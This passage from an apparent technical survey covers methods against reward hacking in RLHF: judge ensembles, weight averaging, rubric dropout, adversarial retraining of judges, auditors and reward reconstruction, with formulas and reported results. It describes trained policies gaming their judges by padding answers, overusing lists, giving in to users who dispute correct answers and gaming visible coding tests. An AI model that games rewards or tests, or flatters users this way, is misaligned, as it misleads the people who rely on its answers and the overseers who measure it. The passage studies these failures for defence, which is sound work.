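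The outlier probability may be useful even without the penalty. On two sets of prompts with Llama2-7B, the researchers stopped plain training when the outlier probability indicated hacking, and the resulting policy did better than one trained with a KL penalty. Early stopping would therefore have been a stronger baseline than the KL penalty, but the main tables do not include it.

The bottleneck also made responses substantially shorter on the two prompt sets where length was measured, and IBL shortened them further. So the judge relied less on length, even though the loss does not specifically target it. With $\beta$ or $\gamma$ below 0.1, however, the share of outliers rose again late in training.

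Standard benchmarks would have barely shown these differences. The bottleneck raised accuracy by 1.2 to 3.8 points on RewardBench and by at most 1.2 on RM-Bench. With the bottleneck, the judge for Mistral-7B was slightly less accurate than the standard one on held-out pairs from its own training data. Yet on helpful prompts, the policy trained on it won 75.5% of comparisons against plain training and lost 8.6%.

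## Combining several judges or varying one at random

A policy trained on a single judge can earn high reward by exploiting that judge's mistakes. Training several judges and combining their scores lowers a false peak that only one judge has, because the others score the same outputs poorly, but it doesn't lower a false peak that all of them share. The effect doesn't depend on the peak's width, so combining judges can remove even a broad false peak that smoothing would leave in place, provided the judges don't share it.

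With $k$ judges and scores $r_1, \dots, r_k$, the usual rules are the mean, the minimum and the variance-penalised mean:

$$r_{\text{mean}} = \frac1k\sum_{i=1}^k r_i, \qquad r_{\text{min}} = \min_i r_i, \qquad r_{\text{var}} = r_{\text{mean}} - \lambda\,\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^k (r_i - r_{\text{mean}})^2.$$

The minimum and the variance-penalised mean are forms of pessimism based on disagreement between the judges. The coefficient $\lambda$ sets how much disagreement costs.

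### One fooled judge or four

Suppose four judges score a good answer and an exploit. In one case the exploit fools only the first judge, and in the other it fools all four. The last row uses $\lambda = 0.5$.

| | Good answer | Exploit that fools one judge | Exploit that fools all four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores | 2.0, 2.1, 1.9, 2.0 | 7, 1, 0.5, 0.5 | 7, 7, 7, 7 |
| Mean | 2.0 | 2.25 | 7 |
| Minimum | 1.9 | 0.5 | 7 |
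| Variance-penalised mean | 2.0 | −1.53 | 7 |

Averaging the four judges' scores cuts the exploit's lead from 5 points to 0.25, but still ranks it above the good answer. A fifth judge that scored the exploit 0.5 and the good answer 2.0 would bring the exploit's mean down to 1.9, just below the good answer's. The minimum and the variance-penalised mean rank the good answer higher with only four judges. When every judge overrates the exploit, there is no disagreement to penalise, and all three rules score the exploit about 5 points above the good answer.

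Taking the minimum can also fail, because one judge that underrates a good answer is enough to lower that answer's combined score. If the fourth judge gave the good answer 0 instead of 2.0, the exploit that fools one judge would have the higher minimum.

The judges also need a common zero point. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, point out that the arbitrary constant in Bradley-Terry scores can differ from judge to judge, which makes the minimum and the median meaningless. If the fooled judge in the example scored everything 10 points lower, it would give the good answer −8 and the exploit −3. Each answer's lowest score would then come from the fooled judge, so taking the minimum would be the same as using that judge alone. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore penalised the squared sum of the two scores in each training pair, a penalty that *BaseReward* later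 tested for a single judge.

### Judges that differ by a random seed

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* tested all three rules in a gold-judge experiment in 2023. Each ensemble had five judges trained from the same language model on the same comparisons. They differed only in the random starting weights of the scoring layer and the order of the training data. In half the experiments, the researchers flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement between human raters.

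With best-of-$n$ sampling from up to 12,500 responses per prompt, the ensembles' final gold score was up to about 30% higher than the average for a single judge when the labels were correct, and up to about 75% higher when some were flipped (the abstract gives 70%). The gold score did not fall when the judges' scores were combined by taking the minimum or the variance-penalised mean. With the plain mean, it fell when some labels were flipped, as one would expect if a single judge's error could still dominate the average.

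The ensembles were less effective under reinforcement learning. Without a KL penalty, taking the minimum or the variance-penalised mean reduced overoptimisation but did not eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 eliminated it without noticeably lowering the gold score. A single judge needed a weight of 0.2, which lowered the gold score considerably. The ensemble's main practical benefit was therefore to let the policy move further from the reference model before the policy's quality fell.

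The researchers also tracked how much the judges disagreed about the policy's responses. With flipped labels, the variance of their scores rose about 2.5-fold when the policy trained on the mean, but only about 20% when it trained on the variance-penalised mean. This fits the explanation that a policy trained on the mean moves to outputs that some judges overrate. Four judges did noticeably better than three, and a fifth usually added little.

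The design favours ensembles in one respect, because the gold judge both supplied the training labels and scored the results. Every judge would learn any bias in those labels, but that bias could not count as an error.

### Errors that every judge shares

Eisenstein and colleagues used human preferences for two of their three tasks. At each of three model sizes, up to 3 billion parameters, they pretrained five copies of T5, an older Google language model, with different random seeds. They made five judges from each copy for each task, which gave 25 judges per task at each size. This let them compare ensembles whose members came from different pretraining runs with ensembles whose members shared one.

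The judges had similar accuracy on ordinary test data. On summaries of Reddit posts, for example, the largest ones ranked 71.4% of pairs correctly on average, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when two of them each picked the best of 16 summaries, they chose the same one 57% of the time if they shared a pretraining run and 40% of the time if they did not. Different pretraining therefore made the judges more diverse in choosing the top-scoring output, which is where a policy exploits them.

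Pretraining the judges separately improved the results. In best-of-64 sampling, a larger judge preferred the selected summary to one from the unoptimised policy in 85.3% of cases when a single judge made the selection, 87.3% with an ensemble that shared pretraining and 90.0% with an ensemble pretrained separately. The ensemble figures use the mean of the judges' scores, which usually worked as well as the more cautious rules or slightly better.

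The method's limits are clearer in reinforcement learning. The table gives the larger judge's average score for assistant policies trained with the smallest judges, at three KL penalty weights.

| KL weight | Single judge | Mean, shared pretraining | Mean, separate pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.43 | 1.50 | 1.51 |
| 0.05 | 1.03 | 1.50 | 1.75 |
| 0.025 | −0.35 | 0.04 | 1.22 |

With the heaviest penalty, the ensembles make little difference. As the penalty weakens, the single judge fails first and the ensemble of separately pretrained judges does best, though its score also falls. The larger judge was trained on the same preferences as the small ones, so it may have shared some of their errors. A prompted language model that had not been trained on those preferences found more reward hacking than the larger judge.

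Eisenstein and colleagues then looked for specific exploits and found five that ensembles did not prevent. Assistants put about half their answers in list form, although lists made up only about 8% of the preferred and rejected answers in the training data. Summaries doubled in length and copied more of the original post. When the judges scored factual accuracy instead, summaries became shorter and left out numbers, presumably because a summary that claims less contains fewer mistakes. These tests used the mean of the judges' scores. Using the minimum could help only if at least one judge scored such outputs lower.

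They suggest that an ensemble measures uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad responses in the training data, but underestimates it far from that boundary, where all the judges may extrapolate in the same wrong direction. They suspect that Monte Carlo dropout, which Viswanathan and colleagues used to group scores, has the same weakness. The latent-distance penalty of Miao and colleagues could in principle detect such cases, since it measures how unusual a response is rather than how much the judges disagree.

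A simple model shows how quickly shared errors use up the benefit of extra judges. Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026), in *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, consider $m$ equally reliable judges that each have to tell a right answer from a wrong one. Each judge's score favours the right answer by 1 on average, with normally distributed errors of variance $\sigma_0^2$, and any two judges' errors have a correlation of $\eta$. The best weighted combination then chooses correctly with probability

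$$\Phi\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{m}{\sigma_0^2\,\big(1+\eta(m-1)\big)}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. With $\sigma_0^2 = 4$, a single judge is right 69% of the time. If errors are independent, four judges are right 84% of the time and sixteen are right 98% of the time. At a correlation of 0.5, the figures are 74% and 75%, and no number of judges gets past 76%. The formula describes ordinary answers, so it is probably optimistic for reinforcement learning, where the policy moves towards the outputs that the judges overrate together.

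### Averaging weights instead of scores

An ensemble of five separate judges needs five times the memory and scoring time of one. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) reduces both by putting three scoring layers on one shared language model. In a gold-judge test with a 1.3-billion-parameter judge, this design reached gold scores similar to those of three separate judges.

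Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024), in *WARM*, merge the judges completely. They train $M$ judges from the same pretrained model, with different data orders and slightly different settings, and average their parameters $\phi_i$:

$$\phi_{\text{WARM}} = \frac1M\sum_{i=1}^M \phi_i.$$

WARM averages the weights of several judges into one judge of ordinary size, and the policy trains on that. If a judge's score were a weighted sum of fixed features, this would give exactly the mean of the judges' scores. Real judges are not linear, and averaging the weights of two networks trained from scratch would normally produce a useless one. WARM works because judges that share pretraining have weights close enough together that the averaged judge is still accurate. It therefore can't use separate pretraining, which gave Eisenstein and colleagues their most diverse ensembles. It also produces only one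 score, so the minimum or variance across judges can't be computed.

Ramé and colleagues argue that averaging judges' weights works better than averaging their scores when some labels are wrong. Each judge memorises wrong labels in its own way, and averaging the weights keeps mainly what the judges have in common. By the same reasoning, a bias shared by all the judges would survive.

On Reddit summaries, a policy trained with WARM beat one trained with a single judge in 79.4% of comparisons. PaLM-L, a large Google model, picked the winners and had also labelled the judges' training data, so the comparisons would not reveal errors in those labels. Increasing the number of averaged judges from 2 to 10 raised the policy's score from a separate control judge and delayed the collapse, but did not prevent it. *Alignment Tampering* (2026) later found that WARM and two other judge designs did not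 stop PPO from amplifying a bias that all of them rewarded.

### Dropping rubric criteria at random

A single judge can also score different things at different times. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) applies this to judges that grade with a rubric, a list of criteria written for each prompt. The judge, a prompted language model, decides whether the response meets each criterion, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met. Many criteria are generic, such as "well-organized", so a policy that learns to open every answer with a neat bulleted summary can satisfy such a criterion on every prompt, whatever the rest of the answer contains.

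Rubric Dropout ignores a random part of the rubric at each training step. Let $s_k$ be 1 if the response meets criterion $k$ and 0 otherwise, let $w_k$ be the criterion's weight, and let $m_k$ be 1 if the criterion counts at this step and 0 if it doesn't. The reward is

$$\tilde R = \frac{\sum_k m_k w_k s_k}{\sum_k m_k w_k}.$$

At least three criteria always count. The judge still grades the full rubric in one call, so the method adds no judge calls.

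Because training uses GRPO, all responses in a group must share one mask (the list of values $m_k$). Suppose a rubric has six equally weighted criteria, and two identical responses meet only the first three. If the algorithm scored one response on the first three criteria and the other on the last three, they would get rewards of 1 and 0, and training would reinforce one while suppressing the other. With a shared mask, they get the same reward. The code derives the mask from the prompt's identifier and the step number, so the mask changes from step to step.

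### What the noise does

Averaged over masks, each criterion keeps its share of the total, so Rubric Dropout does not lower false peaks the way a minimum does. Yang and colleagues instead point to the noise it adds. If dropout removes each criterion independently with probability $f$, and $\delta_k$ is the difference between a response's result on criterion $k$ and the group's average, the response's total lead over the group has variance

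$$f(1-f)\sum_k w_k^2\,\delta_k^2.$$

Suppose two responses both lead by 2 points. The first leads on one criterion with a weight of 4, and the second leads on four criteria with a weight of 1 each, with $\delta_k = 0.5$ for every criterion. At $f = 0.5$, both leads average 1, but the standard deviation is 1 for the first and 0.5 for the second. Training therefore gets a steadier signal from the response that is better in several ways. Yang and colleagues offer this as an intuition, not an established mechanism.

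GRPO's division by the spread of rewards may also matter, and their formula leaves it out. Suppose a rubric gives a weight of 4 to a neat template and 1 to a piece of content, and a group has one response for each combination of meeting or missing the two criteria. On the full rubric, training pushes four times as hard for the template as for the content. On steps where only the content criterion counts, the division scales up the content difference to the size the template difference has when only the template counts. If each criterion counts half the time, independently of the other, the average push for the template is only 1.6 times the average push for the content. So dropout can shift effort away from a dominant criterion as well as add noise.

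Rubrics often state the same requirement several times. One medical rubric, for example, has three criteria that all require the answer to say when a childhood elbow injury becomes rare. If dropout removes each criterion independently with a probability of 0.5, all three disappear together only 12.5% of the time. Otherwise, at least one copy still rewards the same shortcut. Block dropout groups criteria with similar wording before training and drops or keeps each group as a unit, so the whole requirement disappears half the time.

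### Results on medical and science questions

Yang and colleagues trained Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on medical and science prompts, using GPT-4o mini as the training judge. The medical rubrics averaged about 30 criteria and the science rubrics about 27. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o mini and a gold judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded the policy's answers to prompts from other benchmarks. Yang and colleagues did not train with the gold judge because it costs 20 times as much per token. The policy, training judge and gold judge come from three different developers, which lowers the risk of the shared blind spots that arose in Liu and colleagues' experiments.

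Without dropout, the 8B policy's gold score on medical questions peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score climbed to 72%. By step 600, the gold score on science questions had fallen about 22 points from its peak, and the policy was padding its answers to the length limit with repeated headings and placeholder lists.

The table shows the average gold score, in percent, over steps 400 to 600 at dropout rates of about 30% and 50%.

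| Policy | Medical, none | Medical, 30% | Medical, 50% | Science, none | Science, 30% | Science, 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| 4B | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| 1.7B | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

Dropout raised the score in eleven of the twelve comparisons and left it unchanged in the other. But the individual medical gains are unreliable. Yang and colleagues repeated only one of these runs, the 4B medical policy at 50%, and the repeat scored 23.1%, slightly below training without dropout. Two runs with the same settings differed by 3.1 points, more than any medical gain in the table. The larger science gains are more convincing, but each comes from a single run.

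The same variation makes it hard to choose a dropout rate. With the 8B medical policy, five rates from 20% to 60% gave scores between 27.7% and 30.1%, compared with 28.2% without dropout. Yang and colleagues recommend 30 to 50%. They also tried POW3R, which gives more weight to the criteria on which a group's responses differ most. It scored 27.0%, which is also too close to plain training to show that it does harm.

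Block dropout at 50% scored 0.8 to 2.8 points higher than ordinary dropout in all six combinations of subject and policy size. The largest gain, for the 4B medical policy, comes from the later of two pairs of runs; in the earlier pair, ordinary dropout scored 1.1 points higher.

The gains on science questions appear to reflect better content. At step 600, the gold judge accepted 55.9% of the 8B policy's results on criteria that ask for a comparison when training used dropout, versus 41.9% when it did not. The difference was smaller on criteria that ask for an example, at 63.4% versus 59.5%. Rewards on the training prompts were about the same with and without dropout, so dropout had not simply slowed learning.

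Dropout reduced the decline but did not stop it. The 8B science policies peaked at 67.5% without dropout and at 69.4% and 69.8% with it, all near step 200. The score then fell by 16.4 points with 50% dropout, compared with 21.5 points without dropout. A developer who can regularly check the policy with the gold judge would do better to stop plain training near its peak than to use dropout and continue to step 600. Dropout kept its advantage when Yang and colleagues extended the 8B runs to two full passes through the data.

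Dropout also does not make the judge less lenient. On 29.5% of all criteria, the training judge gave the 8B science policy credit that the gold judge refused, even with 50% dropout, compared with 37.3% without dropout. If the judge accepts vague claims on most criteria, those claims still earn reward under every dropout mask.

### Pooling models without training a policy

A designer who has some questions with known answers can measure how far to trust each model in a pool. For SLOP, short for sharpened logarithmic opinion pool, Wang and colleagues multiply the probabilities that several models give a response, each raised to its own weight:

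$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \prod_{i=1}^m p_i(y \mid x)^{\omega_i}.$$

Suppose two equally weighted models give one response probabilities of 0.3 and 0.3, and another 0.9 and 0.01. Averaging ranks the second response higher, but multiplying ranks the first higher, by 0.09 to 0.009. Multiplying therefore penalises disagreement, somewhat as taking the minimum does. The pool can also include ordinary judges, with their scores used in place of log probabilities.

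SLOP works at inference time, when a finished model answers questions. A reference model writes several candidate responses, every model in the pool scores them, and the weighted total of the scores determines which one is returned. An algorithm adjusts the weights to raise the share of correct choices on 200 calibration questions.

In one test, an image-and-text model answered multiple-choice science questions together with an artificial judge whose accuracy the researchers controlled. When that judge was right less than about 40% of the time, roughly the rate for guessing, calibration gave it a negative weight, so its preference for an answer counted against that answer. None of the rules for combining scores described above can do this, because they have no way to identify which judges are wrong.

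The other test pooled four small language models on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over 20 to 200 candidate responses. The third column shows the best accuracy from choosing responses by either a single model's score or the plain sum of scores.

| Model writing the responses | One response | Best uncalibrated choice | Highest calibrated score |
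|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3 1B | 43.7 | 59.4 | 62.8 |
| Qwen2 1.5B | 44.1 | 63.2 | 66.0 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 63.6 | 75.5 | 76.9 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 81.5 | 84.5 | 84.3 |

Most of the improvement comes from having several candidates to choose from, and calibration adds at most 3.4 points. When Gemma wrote the responses, calibration gave Phi-3.5-mini more than three times the weight of any other model, so the pool mostly selected answers to which the strongest model assigned high probability. Phi-3.5-mini alone did much better with one response. Nobody trained a policy on the pooled score, so these results do not show whether a policy could learn to exploit it.

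## Finding false peaks and training them away

Ensembles and random masks work without anyone knowing where a judge's false peaks are, but designers can also look for those peaks directly. They search for outputs that the judge overrates, add them to its training data as bad examples, retrain the judge and search again. Because the correction comes from examples, it can lower a broad false peak as well as a narrow one, provided the search reaches it. Overrated outputs are hard to recognise without human labels, since good outputs score high too.

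### Lowering whatever the search finds

The simplest version of the loop skips that check and lowers the score of everything the search finds. It comes from offline design, where engineers have a fixed set of past designs, such as proteins or robot bodies, and measurements of how well each performed. They train a network to predict performance, then use gradient ascent to change a design in small steps that raise the prediction. The ascent often ends at a bad design that the network overrates, which is the same failure as reward hacking.

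Trabucco, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *Conservative Objective Models for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization*, run the ascent while the network is still training and minimise

$$\mathcal{L} = \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{D}\big[(f(x)-y)^2\big] + \alpha\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\mu}[f(x)] - \mathbb{E}_{D}[f(x)]\Big).$$

$f(x)$ is the predicted performance of design $x$, $y$ is its measured performance and $D$ is the dataset. The ascent starts from designs in the dataset and takes 50 steps, and $\mu$ is the distribution of its end points. The loss pushes predictions down at those end points. It also pushes them up at the designs in the dataset, so that the network does not lower its predictions everywhere.

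If the network could fit each design separately, the minimum for a design in the dataset would be

$$f(x) = y + \alpha\left(1 - \frac{\mu(x)}{D(x)}\right),$$

where $\mu(x)$ and $D(x)$ are how often the design appears among the end points and in the data. With $\alpha = 0.5$, a design that the ascent reaches three times as often as it occurs in the data scores 1 below its measured value. A design that appears equally often in both keeps its correct score. The pressure on a false peak therefore eases once the ascent stops favouring it.

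Trabucco and colleagues prove that with a large enough $\alpha$, and under idealised assumptions about the network, the average prediction at the end points is no higher than the true average. The proof covers only points that the ascent used in training can reach, so they stop the final search after 50 steps. A longer search could leave the region where the predictions are conservative.

On seven benchmark tasks, each method proposed 128 designs and was scored on its best one. Conservative models averaged a normalised score of 0.985, compared with 0.750 for ascent on an ordinary network and 0.852 for ascent on the mean of several networks. Ordinary ascent did badly on one robot-body task, where its best design scored 0.293, below the 0.565 of the best design in the data. It worked well on a short DNA sequence task, where it scored 0.977 and the conservative model scored 0.945.

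### A pessimistic judge of text

Text has no gradient to climb, so Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, use best-of-$n$ sampling as the search. Their method, pessimistic reward fine-tuning (PET), starts from an ordinary judge and solves

$$\min_r \max_\pi\; \big[V_r(\pi) - V_r(\pi_{\text{ref}})\big] + \beta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{BT}}(r),$$

where $V_r(\pi)$ is the average score that judge $r$ gives to the responses of $\pi$, and $\pi$ ranges over ways of picking one response out of $n$. The inner maximisation needs no training, because nothing can earn a higher score from a judge than that judge's own favourite. At each step, the base policy writes 64 responses and the judge picks one. Training then lowers the pick relative to an ordinary response, while the Bradley-Terry loss keeps the judge in agreement with the labelled pairs. The weight $\beta$,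 which is separate from the KL penalty's, was 10.

Xu and colleagues trained Pythia 1B to summarise Reddit posts with PPO. A larger language model then compared the summaries with human-written ones. The table gives the win rate, with the policy's KL divergence from the reference model in brackets.

| Judge | With a KL penalty | Without a KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40.2% (9.2) | 7.2% (192.6) |
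| Pessimistic | 36.0% (11.6) | 40.8% (114.0) |

Without the KL penalty, the policy collapsed under the ordinary judge but not under the pessimistic one. The policy trained with the pessimistic judge was still no better than ordinary training with the penalty, with nearly equal win rates of 40.8% and 40.2%. Combining the pessimistic judge with the penalty lowered the win rate, probably because the combination was too cautious. PET did better on a second task, continuing film reviews in a positive tone, where it scored 98.3 against 91.8 for ordinary training with the penalty. On that task, the same model supplied the preference labels and evaluated the results.

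Best-of-64 sampling moves at most about 3.2 units of KL from the policy it samples, so the search stayed close to its starting point. The PPO policy moved 114 units and still wrote good summaries. The retrained judge therefore worked far outside the region where the search had corrected it, at least in this one test with a small model.

Xu and colleagues also prove a guarantee, but it covers only best-of-$n$ sampling and is very loose. If scores lie between −5 and 5, the average scores of two policies can differ by at most 10 points. With 100,000 comparisons and 95% confidence, the theorem's upper bound on this difference is at least 75.

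### Asking a second judge

PET lowers good responses along with bad ones and relies on the labelled pairs to limit the damage. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, use a second judge to pick out the overrated responses. Their method, Adv-RM, trains a separate search policy by reinforcement learning. With $r_1$ for the judge under attack and $r_2$ for the second judge, the search policy's reward is

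$$r_{\text{adv}}(x,y) = \begin{cases} r_1(x,y) - \lambda\, r_2(x,y) & \text{if } r_1(x,y) > T(x), \\ r_1(x,y) - C & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The threshold $T(x)$ is the average score that $r_1$ gives to an ordinary policy's responses to the prompt. The constant $C$ sets the penalty for scoring below that threshold. The paper sets $C$ to −25, but the formula works as described only with +25. The weight $\lambda$ was between 8 and 12.

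A high $\lambda$ separates bad responses from good ones that the judges score differently. Suppose the two judges give one response 5 and 2, and another 1 and −2, on a scale where ordinary responses average 0. The gap is 3 in both cases, so $\lambda = 1$ would reward them equally. With $\lambda = 10$, the search policy receives −15 for the response that both judges score above average and 21 for the one that only $r_1$ does.

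Each round has four parts:

1. The search policy trains on this reward, and the system collects the responses it writes along the way.
2. A filter keeps responses that score above $T(x)$ and have an unusually large $r_1 - \lambda r_2$, more than 1.96 standard deviations above the average for ordinary responses.
3. The system pairs each one with an ordinary response of above-average score and labels the ordinary response as the better one.
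4. It adds about 1,000 of these pairs to the original preferences and trains a new judge from scratch.

Bukharin and colleagues checked the search against a gold judge with 70 billion parameters. They counted a response as a success only if $r_1$ scored it above average and its gold score was more than 1.96 standard deviations below average. With four attempts per prompt, the search policy succeeded on all 128 test prompts. On training prompts it succeeded 93% of the time. That rate fell to 16% when the two judges had equal weights, and to zero without the threshold.

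In the same experiment, greater disagreement between judges went with a lower gold score among the search policy's responses (correlation −0.70), but hardly at all among ordinary responses (−0.05), where the judges disagreed much less. A large disagreement is therefore a usable substitute for a human label, but penalising small disagreements during policy training would mostly add noise.

The search also worked on published judges. A search policy with 8 billion parameters attacked judges with 27, 70 and 340 billion, and human raters agreed that the judge had preferred the worse response in 100%, 83% and 79% of pairs, respectively, with about 50 pairs per judge. The attacks rarely carried over from one judge to another, so a second judge can expose them, but designers have to repeat the search for every judge they train.

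In the gold-judge test, policies trained with the retrained judges reached only a slightly higher best score but maintained it much better. With real preference data and other language models as evaluators, the policy kept improving on its starting point for two to three times as many steps as with an ordinary judge. Accuracy on RewardBench rose only from 83.3% to 84.0%. A method that takes less compute, skipping the search and adding random responses from other prompts to the training data, was also a strong baseline.

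In step-by-step reasoning, a search for false peaks can start from steps known to be correct. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) trains a generator to turn correct steps into wrong ones that the judge still accepts. This method does not need a second judge, but it depends on knowing whether each altered step is wrong, which is not possible in open-ended writing.

### An auditor in the reward

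*Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* leaves the judge as it is and trains a second network, the auditor, to recognise overrated responses. The auditor reads the judge's internal representation of a response and estimates the probability $A$ that the high score is genuine. Its good examples are preferred responses from the original data, which the researchers also check against a measure of true quality. Its bad examples come from a search policy that maximises

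$$r(x,y) + \lambda_A \log A(x,y)$$

minus a KL penalty. With $\lambda_A = 0.5$, a response costs the search policy 0.35 points if the auditor gives it an even chance of being genuine and 2.3 points if the auditor gives it a 1% chance.

Some of the search policy's high-scoring responses are good, so the method needs a rule for choosing bad examples. It computes

$$s = (1-c)\,g, \qquad g = \max\left(0,\; \frac{r(y_h) - r(y_c)}{|r(y_c) - r(y_r)|}\right),$$

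where $y_h$ is the search policy's response, and $y_c$ and $y_r$ are the chosen and rejected responses to the same prompt. The value $c$ is the cosine of the angle between two directions in the judge's internal representation, from the rejected response to the chosen one and from the rejected response to $y_h$. If the chosen and rejected responses score 2 and 1 and $y_h$ scores 4, then $g$ is 2. With $c = 0.9$, the response improves on the rejected one in the same direction as the chosen one, and $s$ is only 0.2. With $c = 0.2$, $s$ is 1.6, and the response probably becomes a bad example. This rule trained the auditor about as well as selecting the examples with a true measure of exploitation.

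The auditor updates mainly when the search policy is getting past it. A memory of 1,000 older responses that it missed stops it from forgetting earlier tricks. After this contest the auditor's weights stay fixed, and a new policy trains on

$$r_{\text{gated}} = r \cdot A^{\gamma},$$

with $\gamma$ at 2 or 3. At $\gamma = 2$, a response that scores 0.9 keeps 0.71 if $A$ is 0.89 and 0.04 if $A$ is 0.21, which were the average values for genuine responses and exploits. The formula requires positive scores. With a score of −2, a low $A$ would bring the reward closer to zero and so benefit the exploit, which matters because Bradley-Terry scores have no fixed zero point.

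The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B. Two columns show exploitation, measured as the percentage of cases in which the policy gave in to a user who disputed a correct answer and the percentage in which it gamed the visible tests of a coding task. The other two columns show a helpfulness score and the percentage of coding tasks in which the policy's code passed hidden tests.

| Training | Gave in | Gamed tests | Helpfulness | Passed hidden tests |
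|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 34.1 | 3.8 | 44.8 | 31.6 |
| Plain PPO | 67.6 | 56.9 | 79.2 | 37.1 |
| PPO with KL penalty | 53.8 | 43.7 | 70.1 | 34.8 |
| Adv-RM | 47.6 | 36.4 | 72.8 | 37.3 |
| Judge retrained on the search policy's responses | 43.1 | 32.3 | 70.4 | 36.8 |
| Auditor | 36.4 | 18.4 | 78.6 | 38.4 |

Retraining the judge on this search policy's responses reduced exploitation more than Adv-RM did, but slightly reduced helpfulness. The paper suggests that Adv-RM's two judges share biases from their training data, so their disagreement does not reveal these exploits. The auditor did much better than retraining with the same search policy.

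The paper attributes this to continuous auditing, and describes a retrained judge as a one-time fix that the policy can eventually get around. But the auditor is frozen during policy training, so its gated reward is as fixed as the retrained judge's. A likelier reason is that the gate can cut a reward almost to zero, while retraining only adds more pairs to the Bradley-Terry loss. The comparison also retrained the judge only once, so it doesn't show how well repeated retraining would work.

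The auditor scored a genuine response above an exploit with a probability of 0.79 to 0.84, depending on the task, where guessing gives 0.5. The paper also reports error rates of 4 to 9%, but these would imply a probability of at least 0.85 on the same responses, so they probably come from an easier set. An exploit that the auditor misses keeps most of its reward, so the policy can learn to produce more like it.

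### Reading the reward from a trained policy

Ordinary policy training is itself a search for false peaks. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR3*, examine a policy after training, work out what reward would explain its behaviour and remove the parts that belong to exploits. Five of its six authors also developed the auditor. The method starts by turning the exact solution for a KL-penalised policy around:

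$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

The term with $Z(x)$ is the same for every response to a prompt, so it cancels when the method compares responses. The method trains a network to pick out the trained policy's response from a set that also contains four responses from the policy before training. The network's score for each response is the reconstructed reward.

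A sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites an internal representation as a combination of a few features, then splits this reward into a sum:

$$\hat r(x,y) = \sum_i \omega_i f_i(x,y) + \text{constant}.$$

Each $f_i$ is the strength of a feature in the response, and $\omega_i$ is its fixed effect on the score. The method flags features that add reward on known exploits and contribute at least two standard deviations more there than on ordinary responses. For example, it flags a feature that adds 0.9 points on exploits and 0.3 on ordinary responses, with a standard deviation of 0.2, because the difference is three standard deviations. It treats a feature that adds 1.5 on exploits and 1.4 elsewhere, with a standard deviation of 0.5, as a normal part of quality. The best version then trains the policy further on $\hat r_{\text{clean}} - \eta\,\hat r_{\text{hack}}$, which removes the flagged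 features from the reward and also penalises them.

To test the reconstruction, Beigi and colleagues trained policies on five known judges. The rank correlation between the reconstructed and actual scores ranged from 0.81 to 0.89, and new policies trained on the reconstructed reward performed nearly as well as the originals. In a gold-judge test, the corrected policy scored 4.38, compared with 3.52 after plain training, 3.78 with a KL penalty and 3.95 with the bottleneck judge of Miao and colleagues. Removing the flagged features without penalising them gave 4.21.

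The method needs roughly 100 to 500 labelled exploits, so somebody has to notice the problem before the method can be used. It also corrects only the reconstructed reward. The original judge still has its false peaks, which the next policy trained on it could exploit.

### How many rounds are enough

A search finds some false peaks more easily than others. Suppose a judge has three false peaks, which each round of searching finds with probabilities 0.5, 0.1 and 0.01 respectively, independently of earlier rounds. If each round finds a given peak with probability $p$, the probability that it is still unknown after $n$ rounds is $(1-p)^n$.

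| Chance of discovery per round | Still unknown after 2 rounds | Still unknown after 10 rounds | Rounds for a 95% chance of discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 25% | 0.1% | 5 |
| 0.1 | 81% | 35% | 29 |
| 0.01 | 98% | 90% | 299 |

Bukharin and colleagues stopped after two rounds because the search no longer succeeded. In this example, if only the two rarer peaks were left, a round of search would miss both 89% of the time, so one failed round is weak evidence that none remain.

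The compute Adv-RM requires shows why designers stop early. An ordinary run took 224 GPU-hours, 32 for the judge and 192 for the policy. Each round of the loop adds the same amount, with 192 for the search policy and 32 for the new judge, so two rounds triple the total. At that rate, 299 rounds would take about 67,000 GPU-hours. The auditor took about 72 hours on eight smaller GPUs.

In practice, the rounds are not independent, because reinforcement learning pulls the search policy towards the easiest false peak, and removing that peak may make the next one easier to find. But if both of Adv-RM's judges overrate an output, the search policy isn't rewarded for producing it, and the chance of finding it stays close to zero however many rounds follow. Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge this limit.

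### New peaks after retraining

Retraining can also introduce new faults in a judge. In Adv-RM, every preferred response in the added pairs comes from an ordinary policy and every rejected one from the search policy. The judge can therefore fit these pairs without measuring quality, by learning to recognise the search policy's style or by favouring whatever resembles the ordinary policy.

Some evidence suggests that training away false peaks can make a judge worse elsewhere. Policies did best when Bukharin and colleagues added about 1,000 pairs to the judge's training data, and worse when they added more. They suspect that the pairs are too similar to each other and that the judge overfits to them. The retrained judge's RewardBench accuracy rose from 61.2% to 64.0% on hard chat questions but fell from 97.2% to 96.1% on ordinary ones. But the search succeeded less often after each round, so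 retraining did not create new false peaks that the same search could easily find. A different search might still find some. When Lyu and colleagues blocked the exploit that a policy had settled on, another soon replaced it.

### When the policy is stronger than the search

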